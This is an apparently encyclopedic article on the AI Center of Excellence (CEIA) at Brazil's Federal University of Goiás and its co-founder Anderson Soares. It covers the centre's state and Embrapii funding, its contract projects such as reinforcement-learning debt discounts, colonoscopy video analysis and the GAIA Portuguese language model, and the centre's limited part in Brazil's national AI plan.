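# Anderson Soares and the AI Center of Excellence at Brazil's Federal University of Goiás

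## How the centre was founded, 2019 to 2020

The AI Center of Excellence (Centro de Excelência em Inteligência Artificial, CEIA) is an applied research centre at the Federal University of Goiás (UFG), a public university in Goiânia, capital of the state of Goiás in Brazil's Centre-West. Anderson da Silva Soares and Telma Woerle de Lima Soares, who both teach at the university's Institute of Informatics, founded it in 2019. She is the director and he is the scientific coordinator. CEIA earns most of its income by building AI systems under contract for companies and public bodies. It matters in Brazil partly because of its size, with more than 1,100 researchers in July 2026 according to press reports, and partly because it is far from the São Paulo universities that lead the country's AI research.

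Press accounts blur the roles of Anderson Soares and Telma Woerle de Lima Soares at CEIA. *Diretores do CEIA da UFG recebem Ordem do Mérito Anhanguera* (Campos, 2026) called both of them directors when the state government gave them its highest honour in July 2026. Official documents are more precise. Telma Soares signed as director of CEIA in the *Termo de Cooperação 2/2024* (SECTI, 2024), an agreement with the state's science secretariat about a robotics event. The *Plano de Gestão* (Instituto de Informática da UFG, 2025) also lists her as director of CEIA, and lists Anderson Soares as coordinator of the bachelor's degree in AI. The Goiânia newspaper O Popular gives his title at CEIA as scientific coordinator.

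Soares has a doctorate in electronic and computer engineering. UFG (2025) lists him as coordinator of a study of how training settings affect the speed and quality of language-model training on different GPUs. Another of his projects that year used AI agents to automate customer support work in business management software. Earlier, the science ministry nominated him and five other Brazilian researchers to an international committee on data governance (O Popular, *Professor da UFG integra comitê sobre conduta de dados em inteligência artificial*).

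His institute had a commercial side that CEIA could build on. It houses Deep Learning Brazil, a laboratory that does AI research and development for clients in several industries. Embrapii, the federal innovation funder, says private companies finance the laboratory entirely. It also names HP, Dell, Google, Microsoft and Samsung among the firms that have carried out projects with the institute, though they are not necessarily CEIA's partners. The Instituto de Informática traces the centre to large projects in its postgraduate programme. The founders gave Campos a similar account, saying they began with research and training inside UFG, then looked for partners in business and abroad, and found a state government willing to treat innovation as public policy.

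### The state's centres of excellence

In 2019, new directors took over at Fapeg, the research funding agency of the state of Goiás, and reviewed what their predecessors had agreed to. They decided to prioritise state money for keeping talented people in Goiás, favouring applied research, and spreading research beyond the capital. Fapeg's *Consolidação das Ações e Programas dos Orgãos e Entidades* (2021), its account of 2019, highlights the accreditation of CEIA among the year's results. UFG, Fapeg and the state's development and innovation secretariat signed an agreement to set up the centre and deliver projects, and Fapeg planned to invest 12 million reais of state money in it.

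This was a large promise for Fapeg, as the state froze R$26.1 million of the agency's 2019 budget. On 4 September a state decree set out new incentives for research and innovation, but a week later a constitutional amendment abolished the fixed share of state revenue that had gone to the agency. The sum Fapeg planned to give CEIA, which the centre had not yet received, equalled about two thirds of the R$17.7 million that Fapeg's research programme paid out in 2019.

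Fapeg's *Relatório de Gestão* (2024) defines a "centre of excellence" as a centre for problem-solving research with social, environmental and economic benefits. The agency expects these centres to do research of international standard and train specialists in fields that matter to Goiás. CEIA was the first. A centre for connected farming technology in the town of Rio Verde was already being planned in 2019, and by 2023 Fapeg was paying to continue building up four centres and to create two more, one in wireless networks and one in hydrogen and sustainable energy. An opinion article in O Popular, *Ciência e decisão*, puts total investment in the policy at more than R$150 million.

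The state recognised CEIA in 2019 and Embrapii did so in 2020, which explains some disagreement about the centre's age. Fapeg's *Relatorio Monitoramento PPA 2020 2024* (2024) still described the centre as being implemented four years after its 2019 accreditation.

### The bachelor's degree in AI

UFG also created a bachelor's degree in AI in 2019, and the first students arrived in 2020. CEIA's founders hold posts in both the centre and the degree programme. Anderson Soares coordinates the degree, and Telma Woerle de Lima Soares coordinates its internships. The course admits 40 students a year. Of the first intake, 15 were finishing in the regular four years and another 17 would finish later, according to O Popular's *Primeira turma de inteligência artificial se forma na UFG*. The 15 finishing on time had received a total of R$1.3 million for practical work during the course, or roughly R$1,800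 a month each.

Soares has called the degree the first in Latin America, but the 2025 plan of his own institute, the Instituto de Informática, calls it the first in Brazil. O Popular and Brasil Escola's *Professor da UFG é o mais influente em Inteligência Artificial do Brasil* (2026) use the same description as the plan. None of these sources compares the degree with courses in Spanish-speaking countries, so they don't support the wider claim. Even the claim that it was the first in Brazil seems to come from the university itself. In September 2025 the degree was still going through official recognition, which the institute's three older computing degrees already had.

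The degree and the centre were also less closely linked than their shared leadership might suggest. One of the institute's aims for 2025 to 2029 was to make it clearer to undergraduate and postgraduate students how they could join CEIA's projects.

### How Embrapii shares the cost of research

State money helped to set up CEIA. The centre turned to Embrapii, the Brazilian Association for Industrial Research and Innovation, for its contracts with companies. Embrapii is a private non-profit that works under a management contract with the federal ministries of science and education. The health ministry joined the contract in 2018. Embrapii uses public money to pay part of the cost of companies' research with accredited groups, which it calls units.

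A group must first win accreditation. Under Embrapii's operating manual (Embrapii, 2020), a term is typically three or six years, and the group must meet targets to stay in. Embrapii's call to federal universities in early 2020 (Embrapii, 2020) gives a good idea of the conditions when CEIA entered. It offered five places, and applicants needed their own staff and laboratories, an approved intellectual property policy, and the authority to sign and run projects without waiting on the rest of the university. They also had to list the projects they had contracted with industrial firms between 2017 and 2019. Under a rule like that, a centre barely a year old would have had to rely mainly on contracts its researchers had signed before it existed.

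Embrapii offered each successful group up to R$6 million over three years. Its money could cover no more than a third of the group's portfolio, so a group needed at least R$18 million of projects to receive the full amount. Embrapii could treat the first year as a trial and end the accreditation if the group missed its targets.

Once admitted, a unit does not have to apply for each project. A company brings it a technical problem, and the two agree on scope, price and timetable and sign a contract. Embrapii stays out of the negotiation, and work begins after 30 to 60 days on average, according to slides by Embrapii (2026) on file at the federal Senate. At least one of the companies must normally be an industrial firm with production in Brazil or a beneficiary of the country's tax law for the computing industry. The manual counts software development as industrial for this purpose, so a centre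 that mostly writes code can take part.

The size of the subsidy depends on the company. Under the terms in Embrapii's *Confira as modalidades* (2025), which the 2026 slides repeat for ordinary projects, Embrapii pays:

- up to one third of a project with a large company, meaning one with gross operating revenue above R$90 million
- up to half of a project with a smaller company or start-up, and of some joint projects that include one
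- up to 90% for a special alliance, which needs a budget of at least R$5 million, two or more units, and two or more companies from different groups, with at least one start-up involved

None of this money is a loan. The company and the unit cover the rest. Companies contribute cash, while the unit can contribute in kind by counting its researchers' salaries or the use of its own equipment and software towards the total.

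For a project that costs R$900,000, for example, Embrapii pays up to R$300,000 if the client is a large company. If the company pays R$450,000, CEIA covers the remaining R$150,000, mostly with staff time and the use of its machines. If the client is a start-up, Embrapii can pay R$450,000, so with the same contribution from CEIA, the start-up pays R$300,000. Sebrae, the national small-business support service, can help very small firms pay their share.

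Costs were split in similar proportions at one of the older units, the computing unit at the Federal University of Campina Grande, in the north-east. Embrapii (2020) told prospective applicants in a January 2020 talk that companies had paid 54.1% of the cost of the unit's 210 projects, which were worth R$377.4 million. Embrapii had paid 30.6%, close to its maximum of a third, and the unit had paid 15.3%.

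Goiás added its own money to the scheme. In 2019 Fapeg announced a R$4.7 million call for Embrapii units in the state and provided half of the money. A later call, Governo de Goiás' *Chamada 06/2021 Embrapii* (2021), required the partner company to be registered in Goiás and to pay at least a third of the project's cost, or half if the law already required it to spend the money on research.

Under the 2020 call, the subsidy covered running costs such as salaries, materials and travel. A project could buy equipment only as a component of its result, and only with the company's money, because Embrapii expected a unit to have its laboratories already. This was a serious gap for an AI group, whose main equipment is expensive computing hardware, and it helps to explain why the state's set-up money mattered. Embrapii's *Orientação Operacional nº 001/2024* (2024) later eased the rules slightly by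 allowing projects signed from April 2024 to pay for equipment maintenance.

Under the manual, the unit and the company negotiate a contract that sets who owns the intellectual property, in what proportions, and who may sell or license it. The unit can give up all its rights only in return for compensation with a measurable economic value. If the company then doesn't use or license the invention by a date set in the contract, and has no good reason, the rights pass to the unit, which has to try to bring the invention into production in Brazil.

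The manual's distinction between "primary" and "secondary" results is awkward to apply to AI. The primary result is the innovation that the company receives at the end of a project. Secondary results are the prototypes, program code and models used to demonstrate or test it; these belong to the unit, which can lend them to the company for a time. A trained AI model could plausibly fit either category, so its status depends largely on how CEIA and its client word the contract. The public sees little of that contract, which must allow publication of the company's name, the project title and a short description, but the parties set the other terms of secrecy.

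Embrapii also expects projects to stop short of a finished product. It supports work at levels 3 to 6 of the nine-level technological maturity scale, roughly from a proof of concept to a prototype working in realistic conditions. According to the manual, such results are too immature to sell or use directly outside the project. As an exception, start-ups that reach level 6 can seek a second round of support for the steps closer to market (Embrapii, 2021). Still, an entry in CEIA's list of Embrapii projects does not by itself show that a system is in everyday use.

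### Brazil's other AI centres

Like CEIA, other AI centres in Brazil were planned around company partners. FAPESP, the research funding agency of the state of São Paulo, issued two calls for such centres in 2019, one with IBM and one with federal partners, and a third in 2021. By April 2024, the three calls had produced 11 centres (Brandão, 2024, *Mapeamento dos centros de Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*). IBM co-funded the one at the University of São Paulo. The federal science and communications ministries and Brazil's internet steering committee backed the other ten, six in the Southeast and four in the Northeast. None is in the Centre-West, although the calls were meant to spread research around the country.

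Many of those centres grew out of existing projects, as CEIA did, but they are funded differently. A FAPESP-backed centre gets several years of funding for a chosen field, and its partner companies help decide what it studies. The one at the Federal University of Ceará works on health care with the firm Hapvida, and FAPESP's *Reference Center on Artificial Intelligence* gives its term as March 2023 to February 2028. A health centre in Minas Gerais launched with a budget of R$15 million, R$5 million of it federal and the rest from companies and the state, according to Agência Minas' *Minas Gerais terá Centro de Inteligência Artificial em Saúde*. Under Embrapii, CEIA has to find a client for each project, so it can grow faster and move between industries, but its research agenda depends much more on what companies will pay for.

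CEIA also started sooner than the first six federally backed centres, whose funding generally began only in 2023, two years after their selection and three years after CEIA joined Embrapii. Brandão estimates that all 11 federally backed centres will receive about R$240 million in public and private money over ten years, not counting contributions from their host institutions. That is around R$4 million a year for the IBM centre and R$2 million for each of the others.

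UFG was further behind in academic output. Brandão counted 72 AI papers from the university between 2019 and 2023, the fewest of the 15 Brazilian institutions listed, compared with 479 from the University of São Paulo. The count is rough because it includes only papers with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords, and so misses much machine learning work.

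## First projects for companies and public bodies, 2020 to 2024

UFG's researchers published few AI papers in these years, but CEIA signed contracts quickly. By October 2021 it had worked for 33 companies in nine states on projects worth about R$40 million, according to O Popular. ABES, Brazil's software trade association, reported that CEIA had signed 67 Embrapii projects worth more than R$100 million by December 2023, and that Embrapii gave it an award for outstanding performance. Embrapii's *Lista de Projetos* (2025) includes more than 100 CEIA contracts signed by the end of January 2025.

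The clients range from the cosmetics company Natura and the meter manufacturer Landis+Gyr to very small firms that share one contract between three. CEIA agreed to find brands on cattle in photographs, count insects in light traps, schedule production in furniture factories, predict breakdowns in city buses and help the users of one app practise lucid dreaming. Although the industries vary widely, most projects involve recognising things in images, extracting information from text or speech, forecasting, or searching for the best plan among many.

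### Discounts for people in debt

Recovery, a company of the Itaú banking group, collects unpaid debts. It manages more than R$147 billion in debt and has over 35 million customers, according to an undated company text on the news site SB24Horas. It needed to choose a discount for each debtor that was large enough for the person to pay but no larger than necessary, since Recovery loses money on any excess.

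CEIA used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Here an action is a discount, and the reward is roughly the money the debtor then pays, minus the cost of negotiating. The program also needs a description of each debtor (the state) and a rule for choosing a discount in each state (the policy). In the standard formulation, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

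r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose someone owes R$1,000 and has a 20% chance of accepting a 50% discount, a 40% chance of accepting a 70% discount and a 60% chance of accepting a 90% discount. On average, these offers bring in R$100, R$120 and R$60, so the 70% discount is best. But Recovery doesn't know the probabilities, and it only sees how people respond to the discount they get. To learn about the other discounts, it has to try them on similar people.

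Recovery's model could not experiment as freely as a chess program, which can play thousands of games against itself. The UFG researcher Luckeciano Carvalho Melo pointed out that Recovery's mistakes cost money and that the outcome of an offer can take months to appear. Renato Avelar, Recovery's finance and data director, said the team therefore first trained the model on the best decisions in the company's historical data. Once the model chose discounts as well as people did, the team let it learn from its own offers.

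Avelar also said that these models learn without human bias. This seems inconsistent with the method, because a model that starts from human decisions can learn the biases behind them.

*Relatório de Projetos de Pesquisa* (2025), UFG's list of finished projects, describes the plan in more technical terms. The system was to collect data on debtors, train on it, test new discount policies on past data, put them into service and keep monitoring them. It was meant to increase payments and reduce the cost of negotiation. These aims can help debtors when a bigger discount brings in more money, but they don't favor discounts larger than needed to get a debtor to pay. The project also included an online marketplace where companies could buy and sell small and medium-sized debts.

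Recovery reported that the new discounts had reached more than 6 million people and that tens of millions of reais "have already been paid". Even R$99 million would be less than R$17 for each person reached, so most of them had probably paid nothing yet. A bigger problem is that Recovery gave no comparison with its old method, and many of these people might have paid anyway. A fair test would assign debtors at random to the old or the new system and compare the money collected. The plan included continuous evaluation on live offers, so Recovery may well have such figures.

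*Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) describes an older precedent for this kind of work, a 2010 tax collection system in New York State that its developers expected to save $100 million over three years. Judging a new policy from old records is still difficult, because the records can't show how people would have answered offers they never received. Researchers were still building test environments for this problem in debt collection when *JUBILEE* appeared in November 2026.

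### The state attorney's office and the DGX A100

The attorney's office of Goiás (Procuradoria-Geral do Estado, PGE) represents the state in court and has many documents to analyse. It wanted CEIA to automate work on legal texts. Soares told O Popular that this would free attorneys to develop arguments and decide how to answer a petition.

The PGE and Fapeg paid R$1.4 million for the project's computer, an Nvidia DGX A100, which the centre inaugurated in October 2021. It is a single server with eight GPUs, which was powerful for a university group at the time. The newspaper called it a supercomputer with the power of about 100,000 conventional computers, but that comparison means little without a specific task. Embrapii's subsidy could not normally pay for such a machine.

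Soares said that CEIA had already committed all of the server's capacity until mid-2023, though this was a plan and not a record of later use. The centre had been waiting for the server to arrive before closing several agreements that depended on it. The prospect of having it had already brought in contracts worth more than its price. Few clients could justify buying such a server for one project, so CEIA planned to share it among them.

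The PGE's own system has a documented purpose but no measured results on record. The most similar system described in detail came from a 2021 project for private legal-services firms. UFG says the software sorts legal documents by type or subject and extracts claim values, party names and relevant case law. A follow-up project added drafting of legal texts.

The PGE also had other suppliers, so automation there isn't necessarily CEIA's work. The legal technology firm COREJUR (2024) named the office as a client in a bid to the state government. The firm also said that it and CEIA had jointly come second in a contest at the federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União, for an AI tool to help staff draft documents.

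A project for another public client, the court that audits the municipalities of Goiás, is better documented. In 2021 CEIA's host institute set out to automate part of each audit by extracting information from the court's documents, cleaning it, storing it in a database and connecting the tools to the court's existing system. An earlier UFG list, also titled *Relatório de Projetos de Pesquisa* (2023), lists a second project with the court as under way in November 2023. Neither list gives the time saved or the number of errors.

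### Repair costs from photographs

Cilia, a company that makes software for car insurers, wanted to speed up vehicle inspections, which often depend on specialists who check photographs one by one. CEIA began its first project for the company in 2021. The project's software finds the parts of the vehicle in a photograph, marks the exact area each one covers, then estimates the hours of repair work and recommends which parts to replace. Adding prices for parts and labour produces a cost estimate.

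New car models are a recurring problem because the software needs labelled pictures of each one. In two later contracts, CEIA worked on training it with computer-generated images. The program that generates an image also records where each part of the car is, so nobody has to mark the parts by hand. The team also worked on reading number plates and chassis numbers.

O Popular reported in 2021 that Cilia could estimate a repair bill within minutes from photographs taken at the scene of the accident or in a garage. The policyholder could then take the money immediately or have the car repaired. The newspaper credited Cilia with the algorithm, while Borges (2026), in *UFG amplia aposta em inteligência artificial*, presented the estimating platform as one of CEIA's projects. Embrapii described the centre's task as improving the inspection process in a product Cilia already had, which suggests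 shared credit.

Borges also reports that the platform won an Embrapii prize as the most innovative technology in Brazilian industry. It was not among the top three projects at Embrapii's first awards for its units, in December 2023, which were a neural sensor, a use for forestry waste and a system for detecting crops, all from other centres. The prize shows that Embrapii, which helped to fund the work, thought highly of it. The published accounts don't give the difference between the platform's estimates and the final bills, which an insurer would also want to know.

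### Autonomous vehicles for Brazilian streets

Synkar, a start-up with close ties to CEIA, develops autonomous robots. An early joint project, with the security company Noleak, was a robot to patrol gated communities. Its cameras detected people and placed them on a map, and Noleak's software then looked for unusual behaviour.

The partners went on to work on perception (recognising what is around the vehicle) and localisation (working out where the vehicle is). A system trained on foreign streets may perform poorly on Brazilian ones, so in 2022 they set out to build a national benchmark. They planned to record roads, squares and junctions from several heights and at several resolutions, using cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They would then use the recordings to test how well software detects objects and separates road, people and vehicles.

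A 2023 project added GPS and motion sensors. According to UFG, its localisation aims included estimating movement from motion readings and changes between camera images, and building a map while tracking the vehicle's position on it. Later contracts dealt with the robots' internet connection, including one for a system that switches between mobile networks, Wi-Fi and long-range radio, and another for choosing routes with good coverage.

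O Popular reported that in 2021 Synkar had contracts to export vehicles to Ireland, Canada, Portugal and Malaysia the following year, and planned to make 200 at first and later 1,000 a year. These were plans, so they don't show how many vehicles Synkar delivered. In 2023 the joint research was only starting to evaluate self-localisation methods, although Synkar already had its own navigation system. In August 2026 Borges still described perception and localisation as technologies under development.

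### Anomalies in colonoscopy videos

Zscan, a medical software company, asked CEIA for software to help doctors notice signs of disease during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors can miss polyps, growths that sometimes become cancerous. *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network for the Detection of Polyps* (2020), a paper from outside CEIA, cites clinical studies in which doctors missed 22% to 28% of polyps. Polyps are also hard for software to detect because they vary in size and appearance, other structures resemble them, and few labelled images are available for training.

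CEIA began by applying deep learning to still images in 2023, and by January 2025 it had a second contract, for video. Video is more demanding because ten minutes at 25 frames a second contains 15,000 frames, so a system that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise 150 false alarms. Embrapii describes the software as support for the specialist, who would still make the diagnosis.

The public descriptions give the aims of both projects but no detection rate, false alarm rate or trial with patients, so there is no basis yet for saying that the software finds disease earlier, its main purpose.

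### The public-tender platform

One CEIA project was software that finds and tracks public tenders. Borges reports that it processed about 1.3 billion notices in 2024. The centre told the newspaper that the software cut operating time by 60% and the need for dedicated staff by 27%.

Borges doesn't name the client, but the description closely matches a 2023 project for Positivo, a Brazilian computer manufacturer that sells to governments. According to UFG, automated programs search public websites and collect notices for the kinds of tender that Positivo can serve. Language models extract the important details and rank the notices by relevance. The platform also warns staff about deadlines, fills in required documents, compares Positivo's products with competitors' and tries to predict what governments will ask for next.

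The 1.3 billion that Borges reports can't be a count of separate tenders. That would mean more than 3.5 million new notices a day, or over 600 a day from each of Brazil's roughly 5,570 municipalities. ALICE, the federal government's own AI tool for checking tenders, examines more than 500 notices a day, according to the procurement site Nova Lei Licitação. ALICE covers only some purchasing platforms, so the national total is higher, but even a hundred times its volume would be about 18 million notices a year, around one seventieth of Borges's figure.

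The number may be a count of something else, since one notice can list many products and a program that repeatedly checks the same websites will retrieve the same notice many times. It could also be a mistake for tenders worth R$1.3 billion. These explanations are all unconfirmed.

The savings are more believable, since searching websites and reading long notices is repetitive work that software can do well, but CEIA gave no baseline for either percentage. A 27% reduction could mean that a team shrank from 11 people to 8 or from 1,100 to 800. It is also unclear whether the 60% covers the whole bidding process or only the search for notices.

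A related project for the company behind Portal de Compras Públicas, a public purchasing website, helps suppliers find tenders that match their products. Matching is difficult because buyers and sellers describe the same thing differently. The researchers planned to compare the wording first, then add dictionaries of synonyms, and finally match descriptions by meaning.

### Language models

Language models became a larger part of the work in 2023. In one project, researchers at CEIA's host institute planned to train the largest Portuguese-language model they could, using GPT-NeoX-20B, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, as a reference. They would then use reinforcement learning again, this time with human instructions, to teach the model to give suitable answers.

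CEIA also signed a contract with Cemig, an electricity company in Minas Gerais, for EnergyGPT, a model for the power industry. At the start of the project, the team expected EnergyGPT to cut the time needed for analyses and reports by 20% to 30%.

Other projects relied on existing products. A call-centre project used ChatGPT and standard speech software, and focused on keeping answers consistent with the company's own information. The centre came to prefer this approach. Telma Soares told Borges in 2026 that training a large model of its own would cost billions, so CEIA adapts models such as LLaMA, DeepSeek and Mistral to each project.

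### What the centre publishes from contract research

No one independent of CEIA and its clients has published a test of any of the results above, partly because Embrapii contracts include secrecy terms. Natura's entry in the public project list is a single sentence about using AI to predict compounds. Recovery has reason to keep its discount rules private, since competitors and debtors could take advantage of them.

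In June 2025 UFG listed the Recovery project, two of the Cilia projects, the first colonoscopy project and several others as "finished and awaiting publication". This seems to be an administrative label rather than a sign that a scientific paper is coming, since projects registered as early as 2012 still had it. UFG's list of funded projects still running that month was about twice as long, at 35 pages.

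The accuracy figures that do appear can be hard to interpret. O Popular reported that Rafael Teixeira, a UFG doctoral student, built software in 2019 that could help prevent complications in people with diabetes six to eight months ahead, with "96% precision". If that means the share of all predictions that were correct, a program that always predicted no complications would score just as well in a group where only 4% of patients developed them.

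Repeat business is more encouraging evidence, because clients who pay for another project presumably found the first one useful, although public money reduces their risk. Cilia signed three contracts and Synkar signed at least five. NeuralMind, a language technology company, returned to prepare a document-reading tool for large-scale use, and an online marketplace for farm products returned to test its recommendations in live conditions.

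The Synkar benchmark offers outside researchers the best opportunity to check the work. One of its stated aims was to make more data available for autonomous navigation. If the partners release the street recordings, researchers elsewhere can test their own models on them and compare the results.

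## The national AI plan and the centre's part in federal policy, 2021 to 2025

Anderson Soares's clearest role in AI policy was international. In 2021 the science ministry (MCTI) chose him as one of six Brazilian researchers for a two-year term in the data governance group of the Global Partnership on AI, a body linked to the OECD. According to O Popular, the group had already held three rounds of discussion, and Brazil's foreign ministry was also taking part.

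Soares described the group's job as comparing national rules on the data that AI systems learn from. The group would weigh the benefits and risks of differences between countries, then look for laws and organisations that could bring the rules closer together. He saw copyright as one problem, and argued that copyright holders don't own the data built into a product but can still stop others from using that data.

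He also thought the group might recommend changes to Brazil's new law on digital government. He was concerned about charges for public data, which he said made products that depend on it unworkable. On jobs, he gave the example of bus fare collectors replaced by electronic turnstiles and asked whether anyone had tried to retrain them.

Soares credited the invitation to the work at UFG. CEIA then had 250 researchers, and 70% of the investment it had attracted came from companies outside Goiás. The group could only recommend guidelines, so the post gave him no direct power over Brazilian law.

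CEIA was less visible in domestic policy. In April 2021 the ministry adopted the Brazilian AI Strategy, which set broad objectives and left more specific actions for later. Nine subcommittees were to help implement it. Their coordinators, listed in MCTI's *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (2022), came mostly from industry associations and public agencies, though two Embrapii units, CPQD and CIMATEC, also held coordinating posts. UFG and CEIA held none. Neither was on the subcommittee on law, regulation and ethics, whose participants included the University of São Paulo's AI centre, Microsoft and Facebook.

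### The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan

On 7 March 2024 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked the National Council for Science and Technology, which he chairs, for a national AI plan. Jornal da Chapada (2024) reported that he wanted a feasible plan that Brazil could show the world, and that he called for a "genuinely Guarani" policy, referring to one of the country's Indigenous peoples.

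The council had about four months. It held six workshops with 300 participants, and 117 public, private and civil society institutions had representatives in the process. The organisers also held more than 30 meetings with individual institutions. The result was the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), presented in July 2024 in Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024). It has 31 projects for immediate impact, many of them already running, and 54 longer-term actions along five "axes". The planned spending for 2024 to 2028 is R$23.03 billion:

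| Part of the plan | Planned spending |
|---|---|
| Immediate-impact projects | R$435 million |
| Axis 1: infrastructure and AI development | R$5.79 billion |
| Axis 2: education and training | R$1.15 billion |
| Axis 3: public services | R$1.76 billion |
| Axis 4: business innovation | R$13.79 billion |
| Axis 5: support for regulation and governance | R$103 million |

More than half of the money, R$12.72 billion, is credit that companies have to repay. Action 48, a loan programme for industry, accounts for R$9.1 billion. Grants from the national science and technology fund come to R$5.57 billion, and another R$2.9 billion depends on the federal budget each year. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much research the government will pay for.

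Eight more actions had no confirmed funding. One was the creation of new regional centres of excellence in AI, although the council presented a national network of such centres as a highlight of the plan.

Lending was the fastest-moving part of the plan. In October 2025 Luis Manuel Rebelo Fernandes, then acting science minister, told a Senate committee that the public lenders Finep and BNDES had put R$5.7 billion into 608 AI-related business projects, more than 60% of the sum planned for Action 48 by 2028. He didn't estimate how many of these projects companies would have carried out without the funding.

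The research grants he listed were much smaller. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), they included R$52 million for AI infrastructure, R$125 million through the national research council and R$98 million for nine research institutes. The government had started to buy a R$1.9 billion supercomputer, which it wants to be among the world's five most powerful. Brazil had also held its first AI olympiad and opened an observatory to track the technology.

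### Who took part in the drafting

The official PBIA documents show no role for CEIA. The final text, MCTI's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025), credits the council's members, the ministry's technical staff and 15 other institutions, including Embrapii. A footnote also credits unnamed "academics". Neither the main text nor the annexes mention CEIA, UFG or Soares.

The July 2024 version of the plan names institutions only for the immediate-impact projects. It lists roles for the federal universities of Minas Gerais, Pernambuco and Alagoas, but not for UFG. It also names two of CEIA's clients for other work: Natura for mapping plant species in the Amazon, and NeuralMind for BERTimbau, a Portuguese language model.

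The minutes of the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia (2024) list nobody from UFG or CEIA as attending the council's meeting of 23 July 2024, where members discussed the draft. *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a set of slides by the ministry official Valadares, lists ministries and federal agencies, again including Embrapii, as the members of the group that monitors the plan.

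CEIA may still have had a smaller part. Neither version of the plan lists the 300 workshop participants, so someone from the centre could have attended. Embrapii could also have passed on what it had learned from CEIA's projects. But the only policy role on record for Soares in these years is the international one.

Anderson Gomes, a director of the Center for Strategic Studies and Management, which helped to write the PBIA, is a different person from Anderson Soares. The Brazilian Computer Society's own AI plan, *Plano de Inteligência Artificial da Sociedade Brasileira de Computação* (Paes, Silva and colleagues, 2024), uses "CEIA" for one of the society's committees, not the UFG centre. It credits nine people, none of whom belongs to UFG.

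UFG seems to have had one link to federal AI policy, through the political scientist Fernando Filgueiras. The Academia Brasileira de Ciências (2024) describes him as an associate professor at the university's Faculty of Social Sciences who studies digital governance. He appears to be the education ministry director who was due to speak at the October 2025 hearing. Nothing in his profile connects him with CEIA.

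### Actions that resemble CEIA's work

Three of the plan's actions resemble what CEIA or its founders were already doing. The similarity may mean the centre could benefit from the plan, but doesn't show that the centre influenced it.

Action 42 is closest to CEIA's daily business. It sets aside R$667 million, from the science fund and companies, to expand Embrapii's AI work. The targets include increasing the number of AI projects by 20% each year and raising the number of Embrapii units qualified to run them from 15 to 35 by 2026. For CEIA this would mean more subsidy but also more competitors. By October 2025 Embrapii had R$102 million for AI from the science fund, and its partners' contributions had brought total investment to R$300 million.

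Action 16 aims to create at least 5,000 places on AI degree courses within three years. UFG's bachelor's degree in AI was an early example of such a course. The target stayed in the plan, although Sandra Regina Goulart Almeida, who represented the Federal University of Minas Gerais on the council, said new degrees devoted only to AI were not essential. Her university had just started a popular data science course, which she considered a good basis for AI projects.

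Action 9 has a budget of R$1.1 billion for Brazilian datasets and language models in Portuguese, and its target was a robust Portuguese model within 12 months. Fernandes didn't mention such a model when he spoke to the Senate 15 months after the plan's launch, although he skipped many unfinished actions to save time. By then CEIA had helped produce a Portuguese model of its own.

### GAIA

GAIA is a language model for Brazilian Portuguese, launched in June 2025. CEIA developed it with the Brazilian Association of AI, the start-ups Nama and Amadeus AI, and Google DeepMind. Celso Camilo and Sávio Teles coordinated the centre's work, according to Google DeepMind's *Introducing GAIA, a Brazilian Portuguese Gemma 3 model*. Soares is not among the eight listed team members. Neither Google DeepMind nor CEIA presents GAIA as part of the PBIA.

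The team started from the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. They continued its pretraining on about 13 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Portuguese text, including scientific articles and Wikipedia. The training ran on three to five Nvidia H100 GPUs and took roughly 3,250 updates of 4 million tokens each.

This taught the model more Portuguese but not how to respond to instructions. Google had already trained a separate chat version of Gemma for that, so the team borrowed its abilities with a method called instruction residuals:

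GAIA = Portuguese-trained base + (Google's chat version − Google's original base)

The calculation applies to every parameter. If a parameter is 0.50 in the original base and 0.53 in the chat version, instruction training added 0.03. If the same parameter is 0.48 after the Portuguese training, adding 0.03 gives a final value of 0.51. With this method, the team doesn't have to collect thousands of example conversations and train on them.

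On CEIA-UFG's *Gemma-3-Gaia-PT-BR-4b-it*, the model's public page, the developers compare it with Google's chat version on four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Test | Google's model | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| ENEM 2024 (national school-leaving exam) | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| ENEM (general) | 74.2% | 74.9% |
| BlueX (mixed exam questions) | 66.3% | 65.8% |
| OAB (bar exam) | 45.0% | 44.2% |

Only the first difference is large. Those two scores would match 118 and 126 correct answers on the full 180-question exam, and chance could explain at least part of that eight-question gap. The other three tests show almost no change. In its announcement, Google DeepMind mentions better results on ENEM and on a test of sentence meaning, for which it gives no scores, and leaves out the two slight declines.

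The developers call GAIA "state-of-the-art", but a comparison with one Google model can't support that. Other researchers would also have trouble checking the results. *Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers have not disclosed the training logs or the detailed composition of the training data. Without the data, nobody outside the team can tell whether the training text included questions from the 2024 exam or discussions of them.

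When GAIA launched, the court that audits the municipalities of Goiás, already a CEIA client, was trying it in a tool for answering questions about documents. The court's technology manager said GAIA gave more detail about the context of a question than Google's model while staying on topic. Five other organisations, including the court that audits the state government, were only planning tests.

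### Adapting foreign models

In her foreword to the PBIA, the science minister Luciana Santos wrote that Brazil wants to develop AI "by Brazilians and for Brazilians", rather than simply import it. GAIA meets this aim only in part. Brazilian researchers chose the Portuguese text and trained the model on it, but Google built the base model and sets the licence. If Google stopped releasing open-weight models, the team would have to find another supplier or keep working with an old model.

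Still, users of an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, keep their documents there and avoid paying a foreign company for each request. For a court with confidential files, that control may matter more than who trained the base model.

CEIA adapts foreign models because of the cost of developing its own, which Telma Soares put in the billions for a large model. If she meant reais, one model could use up the entire budget of Action 9, which also has to pay for datasets. Her argument is strong for large models, but a university can afford to develop small ones.

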